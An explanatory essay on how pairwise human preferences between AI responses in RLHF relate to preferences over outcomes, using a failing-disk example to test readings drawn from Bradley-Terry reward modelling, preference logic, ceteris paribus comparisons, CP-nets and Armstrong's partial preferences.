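# What a choice between two AI responses says about preferences over outcomes

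## Responses, outcomes and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. A person reads a prompt and two or more replies from a model, then marks which reply is better. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices so it can score any reply, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters preferred replies from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, even when the InstructGPT model was more than a hundred times smaller.

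People who ask for a reply usually want something beyond the text. A user whose disk is failing wants the files back, and advice that reads well may not recover them. When a rater compares two pieces of advice, each could lead to several results. Does choosing one mean that all its results are better, that its likely result is better, or nothing about results? Logicians asked a similar question about preferences between propositions well before language models existed. The answer matters in practice for RLHF because a reward model has to score replies that no rater has compared.

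From here on, a *response* is the text an AI produces for a prompt, and a *rater* is the person who chooses between responses.

### How developers collect comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so some 33,000 training prompts yielded roughly ten times as many comparisons. The contractors had to infer what the user wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. When labelling the training data, they put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations.

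In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a more recent dataset, each label came from a detailed procedure. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA from more than 6,400 annotators. Each task paired two responses to the same prompt from different language models, and three to five annotators judged each pair independently. An annotator first rated both responses on five axes: correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. The annotator then chose one of seven options: either response was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither was valid. They justified the choice in one or two sentences. Annotators could check facts with a search engine but could not consult a language model.

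In the final ranking, annotators considered overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and normally used length and complexity only to break ties. No axis covers what happens after a user acts on the response, although a rater may well consider this when judging helpfulness. Annotators also skipped every prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which removes many of the cases where consequences matter most. They would probably have kept a question about a failing disk, because the guidelines allowed computing questions that need no real code.

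Wang and colleagues then filtered the raw labels, discarding any pair for which at least one annotator had found neither response valid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. They released the pairs that averaged out to a tie but did not use them to train reward models.

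Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, shows other ways developers collect preferences, including an eight-point scale without ties from Anthropic's early work, a public leaderboard where voters can declare a tie, and a plain thumbs up or down. Lambert reports that, whatever the format, almost everyone eventually reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response. Companies seldom publish their instructions to raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions against treating such data as ground truth because raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

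### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a list of triples, each containing a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model as a function that assigns a real number $r(x,y)$ to each prompt and response pair. In practice, the function is a language model with a small linear layer added. The model processes the prompt and response together, and the linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*.

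These numbers need a link to choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one response being chosen over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is chosen over". Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 0.73 chance of being chosen, which rises to 0.88 for two points and 0.95 for three. The difference in score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if raters choose the first response three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. The model uses probabilities because choices vary. The raters who labelled InstructGPT's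 training data, for example, agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss that is small when the model gives a high probability to the choices raters actually made. For one comparison it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

and training lowers its average over the dataset. Suppose the network starts by scoring the chosen response two points below the rejected one. It then gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.12, and the loss is 2.13. At equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the chosen response two points ahead it is 0.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference $d$ is $\sigma(d)-1$, so a pair in the wrong order by two points pushes on the scores about seven times as hard as a pair in the right order by two points. For prompts with a full ranking, Ouyang and colleagues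 averaged the loss over all the pairs and processed them together, because the model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into the dataset one by one.

The method has changed little since then. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, trains a 72-billion-parameter network with the same loss and treats the score as a proxy for response quality.

If a developer adds the same constant to the scores of both responses in a pair, the difference between them doesn't change, and neither does the probability or the loss. The data therefore determine the score only up to a constant, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant by convention, shifting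 the scores until responses written by their contractors averaged zero. A score of zero is not a natural boundary between good and bad, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility.

Real choices also may not fit the formula. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which raters mostly choose one response over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting the scores then gives the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones. The closest probabilities are those with the lowest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the pairs in the data.

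Some developers record how strongly a rater prefers a response, as well as which one the rater prefers. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin inside the loss, which trained the reward model to score two responses further apart when the rater saw a wider gap in quality. Lambert adds that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Such grades are not utilities. In NVIDIA's guidelines, "much better" means that the responses differ by at least two points in helpfulness, and a rater can give that grade without any view on how much better off the user will be.

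This procedure doesn't record outcomes. The network scores each response to a prompt, the label records which response a rater chose, and the loss compares the two scores. The fitted score can reflect what happens to users only if raters considered consequences and the text contains clues to them that the network can use.

### Response, outcome and utility

An *outcome* is a full description of what happens after someone acts on a response, in the respects the rater cares about. A response seldom determines its outcome, because the outcome also depends on facts the response doesn't specify, such as the condition of a disk. Each response therefore has an *outcome distribution*, which consists of the possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Utility*, written $u$, is a number for how good an outcome is by the rater's own standards.

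The function $r(x,y)$ scores a response, $u(o)$ scores an outcome $o$, and $p(o \mid x,y)$ is the probability of that outcome if the user acts on the response. Of these, the Bradley-Terry model includes only $r$, so drawing a conclusion about outcomes from a fitted score requires an assumption that connects $r$ to $p$ and $u$.

Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, traces the separation of $p$ from $u$ to the *Port Royal Logic* of 1662, in which Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole advised anyone seeking a good or avoiding an evil to weigh how probable it was as well as how good or bad it would be. A reward model, by contrast, maps text to a single number, so it can give the same score to a safe, modest response and to an excellent one that carries a small chance of disaster.

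OpenAI ran into this gap when collecting labels for InstructGPT. Early in the project, raters had to mark whether a response was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They instead asked about features that a rater can find in the text, such as whether it contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. The instructions for the final evaluations still told raters to consider outcomes when choosing between similarly helpful responses with different faults. Raters were to ask which response was more likely to harm the end user, which depends on $p$ and $u$.

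The literature also uses "outcome" in other senses. Pukdee and colleagues use it for the items being compared, which are called responses here. Lambert describes an "outcome reward model" as one that predicts whether a worked solution ends in the correct answer.

### The failing disk

The example used throughout is a user who writes that a disk is failing and asks what to do. Response A advises running a repair command now, and response B advises copying the disk first. The outcome depends on the condition of the disk, which the user cannot see.

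| State of the disk | Probability | Outcome of A | Outcome of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8 | Full recovery | Most files back |
| Worn | 0.1 | Full recovery | Half the files back |
| Broken | 0.1 | Total loss | Half the files back |

Adding up the rows gives the two outcome distributions. Response A leads to full recovery with probability 0.9 and to total loss with probability 0.1. Response B recovers most files with probability 0.8 and half of them with probability 0.2. Where an argument needs utilities, full recovery has utility 100, most files 80, half the files 50 and total loss 0. We assume for now that these probabilities are correct and that the rater knows them.

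The rater picks A. The dataset gains one triple, made up of the prompt, A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, and training raises the score of A relative to that of B. The record doesn't include the table or the utilities, and it includes the possibility of total loss only if the text of response A mentions that risk.

Suppose a language model produces a third response, C, to the same prompt. C advises a harsher repair command, which leads to full recovery with probability 0.6 and total loss with probability 0.4. No rater has compared C with anything, but C has the same two possible outcomes as A, with different probabilities. Whatever a learner has inferred about those outcomes from the preference for A over B will therefore affect how it ranks C.

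This makes C a convenient test for any *reading*, meaning an account of what a choice between two responses implies about their outcomes. What does the choice of A over B imply about total loss? And would a learner that holds the reading go on to pick C over B? There are five readings to put through the test:

1. Every outcome of A is better than what B would have brought.
2. At least one outcome of A is better than what B would have brought.
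3. The typical outcome of A is better than the typical outcome of B.
4. The average utility of A's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is higher than that of B's, a quantity that decision theorists call expected utility.
5. The rater judged A to be the better response, and the choice implies nothing about the outcomes of either.

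## First reading: every outcome of the chosen response is better

Suppose a rater who picks A over B means that anything A could lead to is better than anything B could lead to. Write $O(A)$ for the set of outcomes that have some chance of following from A. The choice of A then implies

$$u(a) > u(b) \quad \text{for every } a \in O(A) \text{ and every } b \in O(B)$$

which is the same as requiring the worst outcome of A to be better than the best outcome of B.

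A developer would have good reasons to want this to be true. A user who followed A would end up better off than B could have left them, however the uncertain facts turned out. A would also be better on average whatever the probabilities, so nobody would need to estimate them, because even A's worst outcome would be better than B's best. If both responses have ten possible outcomes, a single choice would give a hundred comparisons between outcomes. The three weaker claims about outcomes (that some outcome of A is better, that the typical one is, that the average is) would all follow, so a learner would not have to decide between them.

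### Kelly's rule, forwards and backwards

A *lifting* is a rule that turns a ranking of single outcomes into a ranking of sets of outcomes. In voting theory, the every-outcome lifting is known as Kelly's rule, after a 1977 paper. Some voting methods return several tied winners and leave the final pick to a tie-break, so to work out whether a voter can gain by lying, we have to decide when a voter prefers one set of winners to another. Under Kelly's rule, a voter ranks set $X$ at least as high as set $Y$ if every candidate in $X$ is at least as good as every candidate in $Y$. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) applies the rule to cases where nobody knows how the tie-break works, and notes that the rule leaves many pairs of sets incomparable.

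This is an advantage for voting theorists. A voting method is Kelly-strategyproof if no voter can obtain a higher-ranked set of winners by misreporting their preferences. Because few sets rank above others, few misreports count as successful, so some methods pass a test that nearly all would otherwise fail. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021), in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, list several attractive methods that pass when voters have no ties in their rankings. Plurality voting still fails in the general case.

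The theorist starts from a known ranking of candidates and asks whether it settles the ranking of two sets. The rule is cautious when used this way, because it sets strict conditions for ranking one set above another. But a learner would have to use the rule in reverse, inferring a ranking of outcomes from a choice between two responses. The learner would then assume that the choice met all those conditions, which implies many claims about what the rater likes, and the rater may reject some of them.

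### What follows from "better"

Logicians studied the backward inference directly by asking what else a person who accepts a statement of the form "p is better than q" must accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), this work is usually considered to have begun with Sören Halldén's 1957 book *On the Logic of "Better"*. Halldén added a sign for "better" to ordinary propositional logic and gave rules for it. If p is better than q, then q is not better than p. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then p is better than r. And p is better than q exactly when p without q is better than q without p, a rule that later authors call expansion.

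Georg Henrik von Wright kept these three rules in *The Logic of Preference* (1963) and worked with two more. One of the two, disjunctive distribution, covers "or". In *Everything Else Being Equal* (2008), van Benthem, Girard and Roy give the example of a traveller who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train, and who must therefore prefer flying to each of them. If the alternatives exclude one another, a preference for "p or q" over "r or s" breaks into four preferences: p over r, p over s, q over r and q over s.

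The failing disk has exactly this form. Response A ends in full recovery or total loss, and response B ends in most of the files or half of them. If the rater's choice of A is a preference for the first pair over the second, distribution gives

$$\begin{aligned} u(\text{full}) &> u(\text{most}) & \qquad u(\text{full}) &> u(\text{half}) \\ u(\text{loss}) &> u(\text{most}) & \qquad u(\text{loss}) &> u(\text{half}) \end{aligned}$$

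The top row is true, but the bottom row is absurd because it ranks losing everything above getting files back. The rater picked A because a loss was unlikely, and the rules don't take likelihood into account. The traveller's case causes no trouble because flying is better than the bus or the train, whichever of them turns up. Von Wright separated risk-free preference from preference under uncertainty, and a rater who can't see the condition of the disk is choosing under uncertainty.

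A learner that uses the four inequalities will pick C, the harsher repair command, over B, because C can end only in full recovery or total loss, and the inequalities rank both above every possible outcome of B. It would pick C even if C destroyed the files 99 times in 100. It also can't distinguish A from C, because they have the same possible outcomes and this reading ignores their probabilities.

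### When both responses can lead to the same outcome

The four inequalities are false but consistent. A learner could satisfy them all by ranking full recovery first, total loss second, most files third and half the files last. But suppose the rater also compares A with C and sensibly picks A. Every outcome of A must then be better than every outcome of C. Because both responses can lead to full recovery or total loss, each of these outcomes must be better than the other and better than itself. No utility function can satisfy these requirements. Even a single shared outcome $o$ causes a contradiction, since it requires $u(o) > u(o)$.

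Kelly's version helps a little because it requires only that every outcome of the chosen response be at least as good as every outcome of the rejected one. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) proves that, for a voter who ranks no two candidates equally, one set can rank above another under Kelly's rule only if they share at most one candidate. Two shared candidates would each have to be at least as good as the other. For A and C, Kelly's rule would make total loss exactly as good as full recovery. Even a single shared outcome must be the worst that the chosen response could bring and the best that the rejected one could.

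Two responses often share possible outcomes. A user may ignore the advice in either one, or discover that a backup has the files. If a learner counts unlikely outcomes as well as likely ones, the strict reading leads to a contradiction on nearly every pair in a preference dataset, because a shared outcome would have to be better than itself.

Halldén's expansion rule avoids the contradiction by ignoring whatever the two sides have in common. But A and C have everything in common, so the rule leaves nothing to compare and cannot capture the rater's sound reason for preferring A.

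### Everything else being equal

The standard repair is to compare outcomes only where everything else about them is the same. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, quote an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. Hansson didn't mean that any round table beats any square table. He meant that a round table beats a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price. This is a preference *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". (Some authors use the phrase for "other things being normal", which belongs with the third reading.)

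Von Wright's remaining principle, amplification, expresses the idea. Take any proposition r that has no part in p or q. Then

$$p > q \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (p \wedge r) > (q \wedge r) \ \text{ and } \ (p \wedge \neg r) > (q \wedge \neg r)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Van Benthem, Girard and Roy use the case of someone who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. This person must prefer a raincoat with boots to an umbrella with boots, and a raincoat without boots to an umbrella without boots. They may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them, because that comparison changes two things at once. The plain every-outcome lifting would forbid it.

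Von Wright gave rules for rewriting his formulas but said little about what they mean, so scholars have had to reconstruct their meaning. Van Benthem and colleagues argue that he had the every-outcome comparison in mind, with everything else held equal. To make this precise, they hold fixed every basic proposition that does not appear in p or q, and group together the possible worlds that agree on all of those propositions. A preference for p over q then requires that, within each group, every p-world is better than every q-world.

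They tested this definition against von Wright's five principles:

- Distribution and amplification both hold in full.
- Asymmetry holds unless p or q is true in no world at all.
- Transitivity holds if the same propositions stay fixed throughout and the middle proposition is true somewhere. It can fail when the fixed set changes from one pair to the next.
- Expansion holds in one direction only. If p and q are both true in the only world there is, expansion leaves no worlds to compare and counts p as better by default.

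Amplification is the most informative of these results because a theory of "everything else equal" has to imply it. The exceptions leave some doubt about what von Wright meant, and van Benthem and colleagues present their account of it as their own claim. They are firmer about expansion, which they reject as a general law.

### Jobs, pay and hours

Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, reached the same repair while working on planning software. They wanted a program to accept general statements of preference, since nobody can list and rank every possible outcome of every plan. They first tried the "at least as good" form of the every-outcome lifting, which they called simple lifting.

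This reading fails on a pair of ordinary statements. Suppose a user says that high-paying jobs are better than low-paying ones, and that jobs with short hours are better than jobs with long hours. The statement about pay implies that a high-paying job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paying job with short hours, and the statement about hours implies the reverse. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, so the user can't also say that they prefer the high-paying one.

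Doyle and Wellman proved that adding more statements does not help. As long as no criterion contains another, simple lifting gives only three grades, however many criteria the user supplies: outcomes that meet every criterion, outcomes that meet none, and everything in between. A job that meets nine criteria out of ten ties with a job that meets one. This would severely limit a learned reward. If correct answers beat incorrect ones and clear answers beat unclear ones, a correct but unclear answer would tie with a clear but incorrect one.

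In the disk example, the lifting produced false comparisons from a risky choice. This example involves no risk and both statements are reasonable, but the lifting still loses the information a user most needs to give, which is how to trade one good thing against another.

Doyle and Wellman's solution is a *contextual equivalence*, which divides outcomes, for each comparison, into classes whose members count as the same in all other respects. "High pay is better than low pay" then compares only jobs with equal hours. However, preferences between classes of outcomes may no longer be transitive: p can be at least as good as q, and q as r, without p being at least as good as r. Someone also has to supply the equivalence. Doyle and Wellman criticise von Wright for leaving "all else" to be determined by the syntax of his formulas, which they say limits his logic to the simplest inferences.

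### Storing the comparisons in a CP-net

A *CP-net*, short for conditional preference network, stores ceteris paribus statements compactly. A user describes outcomes by their features. For each feature, the user names its parents, which are the other features that affect the user's preference about it. The user then ranks the feature's possible values once for each combination of its parents' values.

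In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. The diner wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup, so soup is a parent of wine. Each entry permits comparisons between dinners that differ in one feature:

1. Fish soup with white wine beats fish soup with red, by the preference about wine.
2. Fish soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with red, by the preference about soup.
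3. Vegetable soup with red wine beats vegetable soup with white, by the preference about wine again.

Together, these preferences rank all four dinners. In the ranking, getting the wrong soup is worse than getting the wrong wine, although the diner never said so. Preferences about a parent feature outweigh preferences about the features that depend on it.

If no feature depends on itself through a loop, a program can find the best outcome in one pass by giving each feature its preferred value after setting its parents. The network doesn't settle trade-offs between independent features. If a user prefers high pay and short hours, and neither preference depends on the other feature, the network doesn't rank a well-paid job with long hours against a badly paid job with short hours. Doyle and Wellman wanted such comparisons left open so that the user could fill them in later.

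Boutilier and colleagues limited CP-nets to decisions in which each action has one known outcome, such as choosing soup and wine. Someone rating advice about a disk does not know which outcome each response would lead to.

### Matching outcomes by the state of the disk

The disk's condition when the user asks for help is the obvious thing to hold equal, since neither response can change it. The learner then compares A with B on a sound disk, on a worn disk, and on a broken disk, which makes three comparisons instead of four.

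| Comparison implied by choosing A | True for this rater? | After matching by state |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery beats most files | Yes | Kept (sound disk) |
| Full recovery beats half the files | Yes | Kept (worn disk) |
| Total loss beats most files | No | Dropped |
| Total loss beats half the files | No | Kept (broken disk) |

Matching removes the false comparison between A losing everything and B recovering most of the files, because the first happens only on a broken disk and the second only on a sound one. The other false comparison remains because both of its outcomes occur on a broken disk.

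The repaired reading still requires A to be better in every state, and the rater never thought it was. They chose A because nine disks in ten are not broken, but they would choose B if they knew the disk was broken. A CP-net for the rater would make the state of the disk a parent of the advice, with A ranked first for sound and worn disks and B ranked first for broken ones. One label with no state attached can't determine all three rankings. Treating it as a ceteris paribus preference ranks A first in all of them, which is what amplification requires when r is "the disk is broken".

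Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* another state by state when it gives a better outcome in every state. Van Benthem and colleagues show that dominance is a ceteris paribus preference. In game theory, a strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do, which amounts to preferring it with their moves held equal. Here, the state of the disk corresponds to the other players' moves. Dominance is an excellent reason to choose an option, and it requires no probabilities. But people also choose options that do not dominate, so the choice alone does not show dominance.

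Some choices do rest on dominance, and the repaired reading handles them well. Suppose C's harsher command works on three quarters of sound disks and destroys the files on all other disks, which fits C's overall chance of success of 0.6. A then does at least as well as C on every disk and better on some. If the rater picks A over C, the learner can compare the two disk by disk and correctly conclude that full recovery is better than total loss. For this to work, a "better" response has to mean one that is at least as good in every state and better in some, because both commands rescue many of the same disks.

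But the dataset stores the choice of A over C in the same form as the choice of A over B, and doesn't mark which choices rest on dominance. A learner that applied the repaired reading to both would draw a true conclusion from one choice and a false one from the other. It would no longer have to pick C over B, because it would have no ranking between total loss and recovering most of the files, but it would still rank total loss above recovering half.

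### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong brought the same idea to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want. In 2019 he was working on a way to combine a person's scattered and sometimes conflicting preferences into one utility function. The inputs were *partial preferences*, comparisons that someone makes inside a simple mental model while holding the rest of the world fixed.

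The first definition appeared that March in *Partial preferences and models*. It splits the description of a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables, which they are not. A partial preference ranks one foreground value, $y^+$, above another, $y^-$, and means that the world $(y^+, z)$ is better than $(y^-, z)$ for every background $z$. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or run home may think about being tired or late, while the GDP of Sweden and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft are background variables.

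Armstrong added that background variables are irrelevant only within a reasonable range, since a person would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on their head. In the disk example, a rater who assumes that the disk is not broken has not compared total loss with half the files, so the false inequality does not follow from their choice. But the choice then gives no information about the rater's preferences concerning broken disks.

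Armstrong asked readers whether anyone had proposed this definition before, and one pointed to the literature on ceteris paribus laws. Another objected that the definition could fail to express a simple preference. Suppose the possible worlds formed two Möbius bands, and a person preferred any world on one band to any world on the other. The twist in a band can prevent the required split into foreground and background. The commenter admitted that the case was artificial.

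What led Armstrong to replace the definition was a much plainer example. It allows only two foreground values, so it can't express "the more people smile, the better the world is", which ranks three smiling people above two and two above one. In July, *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* therefore redefined a partial preference as a *preorder*. This is any relation "at most as good as" that holds between each world and itself and carries along chains. If $n$ and $m$ are numbers of smiling people and $v$ and $v'$ describe everything else, then

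$$w(n, v) \le w(m, v') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad v = v' \text{ and } n \le m$$

The condition $v = v'$ is the ceteris paribus clause. It divides worlds into chains, one for each way the rest of the world could be, and worlds in different chains are not comparable.

Armstrong then turned each chain into utilities. Number its worlds from the worst, $k = 0$, to the best, $k = n_i$, and set

$$U(w_k) = 2k - n_i$$

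A chain of four worlds gets $-3, -1, 1, 3$, and a chain of three gets $-2, 0, 2$. A world that the preference doesn't cover gets zero. Each step up a chain adds 2, and every chain is centred on zero, so the worlds that the preference covers neither gain nor lose as a group.

Preorders can also contain branches, and circles, as when someone thinks that each city round Australia's coast is nicer than the one before. Armstrong's general method merges the worlds in a circle into a single point. It then chooses utilities that respect the remaining order and have an average of zero. To make the gaps between neighbours as even as possible, it minimises the sum of the squared gaps while keeping their average at 2. If a person prefers apples to bananas and apples to peaches, but has no view on bananas against peaches, apples get $4/3$ and the other two get $-2/3$ each.

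The sharpest objection was to centring every chain on zero. One reader imagined a person who prefers more social connection when everyone's basic needs are met, and prefers a country with a good safety net when living in extreme poverty. These two preferences concern different worlds, so they form separate chains. Both chains average zero, which makes a life of extreme poverty as good on average as a life with every need met. Armstrong answered that the person would have a third preference, for having one's needs met over extreme poverty, and that a full utility function would include it. That is a fair answer, but it implies that comparisons with everything else held equal can't settle how good the different backgrounds are.

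A second reader found that the numbers depend on how finely one divides up the worlds. In a chain of four worlds the best one scores 3, and in a chain of three the best one scores 2. Adding two worlds to the bottom of the shorter chain that differ from its worst member by the position of a single atom raises its best world's score to 4, above the best world in the other chain. Armstrong proposed treating such tiny differences as a separate partial preference with a very low weight, so someone has to judge the strength of a preference before the method can use it.

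By September, in *Toy model piece #4*, Armstrong described both definitions as failed attempts. Preorders allowed too many kinds of structure, so the third version used a one-to-one map that sent each world to a slightly worse one, such as the same world with one person fewer. Following the map from world to world again produced chains, but Armstrong now assigned relative utilities only within a chain and no longer compared one chain with another. A reader asked how a one-to-one map could express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, and Armstrong suggested splitting it into two preferences.

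The same post explains why no single division into foreground and background will work for all worlds. An idyllic village, a civilisation confined to Earth and one that spans the stars can each gain or lose a person. But an idyllic village can't have a trillion inhabitants, so some combinations of population and background describe no possible world. "Everything else equal" may therefore have no meaning for large changes, even though it makes sense for small ones.

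A partial preference compares two worlds, but a choice between risky options cannot be reduced to one such comparison. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, Armstrong discussed whether ten firefighters should go in to save a relic if there is a 10 percent chance that all of them will die. Answering meant weighing the relic's history, the feelings of those who revere it, the firefighters' acceptance of danger and the years of life at stake, and then treating a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths as roughly one certain death. Armstrong concluded that the answer was a collection of partial preferences connected by reasoning, and should not count as a partial preference itself. The rater's choice of A over B likewise combines a liking for full recovery, a dislike of total loss and an estimate of how often disks are broken, but the label records only the resulting choice.

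## Second reading: some outcome of the chosen response is better

The first reading gave the learner two false inequalities about the disk because it required every outcome of A to be better. Perhaps a rater who picks A means only the weaker claim that A could lead to something better than B could, such as a full recovery. That claim is true of many more choices, since people who accept a risk usually hope for some good result.

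The phrase is ambiguous, though, because it leaves open what A's good outcome has to beat. Write $a$ for an outcome of A, $b$ for an outcome of B, $\exists$ for "there is" and $\forall$ for "for every". The phrase then has three versions:

- **Some beats some:** at least one outcome of A is better than at least one outcome of B, or $\exists a\,\exists b: u(a) > u(b)$.
- **One beats all:** a single outcome of A is better than every outcome of B, or $\exists a\,\forall b: u(a) > u(b)$.
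- **Better for each:** for each outcome of B, A has a better one, and it may be a different one each time, or $\forall b\,\exists a: u(a) > u(b)$.

Published definitions of these rules don't all put the two sides in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first defines "better for each" as above, with the better outcomes on the preferred side, but a later formula with the same symbol swaps the two sides. Here the chosen response always comes first, and $>$ always means "better".

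### Comparing best cases and worst cases

Suppose the rater can rank any two outcomes and each response has finitely many. "One beats all" and "better for each" then say the same thing. If A has something better than each outcome of B, it has something better than B's best outcome, and that one outcome beats everything else in B as well. Both versions compare best cases:

$$\max_a u(a) > \max_b u(b)$$

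"Some beats some" is weaker, because it only needs A's best outcome to beat B's worst.

A rater who worries about danger would compare the other ends of the two sets. If every outcome of A is better than some outcome of B, then A's worst outcome is better than B's worst:

$$\min_a u(a) > \min_b u(b)$$

The *Egli-Milner rule* ranks A at least as high as B if and only if A's best outcome is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. Computer scientists first used it in denotational semantics, which gives programs mathematical meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shi and Sun built a preference logic on it in 2021. The rule does not rank A against B in the disk example, because A has the better best case and B has the better worst case.

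### Judging by potential or by danger

Some raters have good reason to compare responses by their best or worst outcomes. A user who asks for ten bakery names will use only one, so a list with one excellent name can be worth more than a list of ten passable ones. The best case matters here because the user chooses among the outcomes afterwards. The worst case matters when an opponent chooses, so someone comparing two versions of a login page should expect an attacker to look for the weakest point in each.

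A rater may also compare responses by their best or worst outcomes because they know what could happen but have no idea how likely any of it is, which leaves them little else to compare. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, cites work on "choice under complete uncertainty" for two refinements of these comparisons. One compares best cases and uses worst cases to break ties, and the other does the reverse.

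The disk user is in none of these positions, because neither the user nor an opponent picks the state of the disk, and the rater knows that most disks are sound.

### What each version teaches about the disk

The example has four outcomes, which a rater could rank in 24 ways if no two are equally good. The true ranking, from best to worst, is full recovery, most files, half the files, total loss. When the rater picks A over B, each version rules out some of the 24 rankings.

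| Version | What the choice of A over B implies | Rankings left | True ranking left in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some beats some | At least one of the four inequalities holds | 20 | Yes |
| Best case | The best of the four outcomes belongs to A | 12 | Yes |
| Worst case | The worst of the four outcomes belongs to B | 12 | No |
| Egli-Milner | The best belongs to A and the worst to B | 8 | No |
| Every outcome | All four inequalities hold | 4 | No |

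"Some beats some" excludes only the rankings that put both of B's outcomes above both of A's. It even allows a ranking with total loss at the top. Had the rater picked B, the learner's conclusion would have been just as safe and just as uninformative, since recovering most of the files is better than a total loss. The learner also can't safely combine several choices under this rule because, as Chang notes, it is not transitive. Under the rule, getting half the files for certain beats A, since half is better than a total loss, and A beats getting most of them for certain, since a full recovery is better still. If the rule were transitive, it would follow that getting half the files beats getting most of them.

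A learner can infer more from the best-case version. If it already knows that a full recovery is better than a total loss, it can correctly conclude that a full recovery is also better than recovering most of the files.

Under the worst-case version, a learner that already knows that having most of the files is better than having half must conclude that total loss is also better than having half. This is one of the two false conclusions from the first reading. If the rater had picked B, the worst-case version would have been right and the best-case version wrong. So the learner needs to know whether the rater compared best cases or worst cases, and the label doesn't record that.

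### The same outcomes with different probabilities

The best-case version gives a true conclusion for the choice of A, but it fails on C, the harsher repair command. C can also end in a full recovery, so a learner that compares best cases will pick C over B, even if C works only once in a million attempts.

All the other versions have this problem too, because A and C have the same possible outcomes. Any rule based only on sets of outcomes must give the same result for C against B as for A against B, however sophisticated the rule is.

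All eighteen lifting rules in the table in Chang's paper face this problem, including one that treats the outcomes both sets share separately from the rest and another that pairs each outcome in one set with a different outcome in the other. A counting rule comes closest to using probabilities, because it prefers a set when enough pairs of outcomes favour it, but it ignores how likely each outcome is. In the disk example, two of the four pairs favour A and two favour B, because total loss counts as much as full recovery despite being a ninth as likely. If we split full recovery into "recovered today" and "recovered tomorrow", four of the six pairs favour A, although nothing about the disk has changed.

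Researchers usually assess such rules by the axioms they satisfy. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2021) does this, building on well-known results about which axioms cannot be combined. But even a rule that satisfied every axiom would treat A and C alike, because the sets leave out the probabilities the rater relied on.

The same gap appears if the rater compares A with C directly and sensibly picks A. The strict best-case version then implies that full recovery is better than itself. Every ranking satisfies the "at least as good" version, so the learner learns nothing. "Some beats some" is slightly more informative because it implies that full recovery and total loss are not equally good, but it doesn't show which is better.

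### When the rater cannot rank every outcome

"One beats all" and "better for each" can differ when the rater has no view on some pairs of outcomes. Suppose one response could recover all of a user's photos or all of their tax records, and another could recover half the photos or half the records. The rater prefers all the photos to half of them, and all the records to half of them, but can't compare photos with records. For each outcome of the second response, the first response has a better one, but no single outcome of the first is better than both outcomes of the second.

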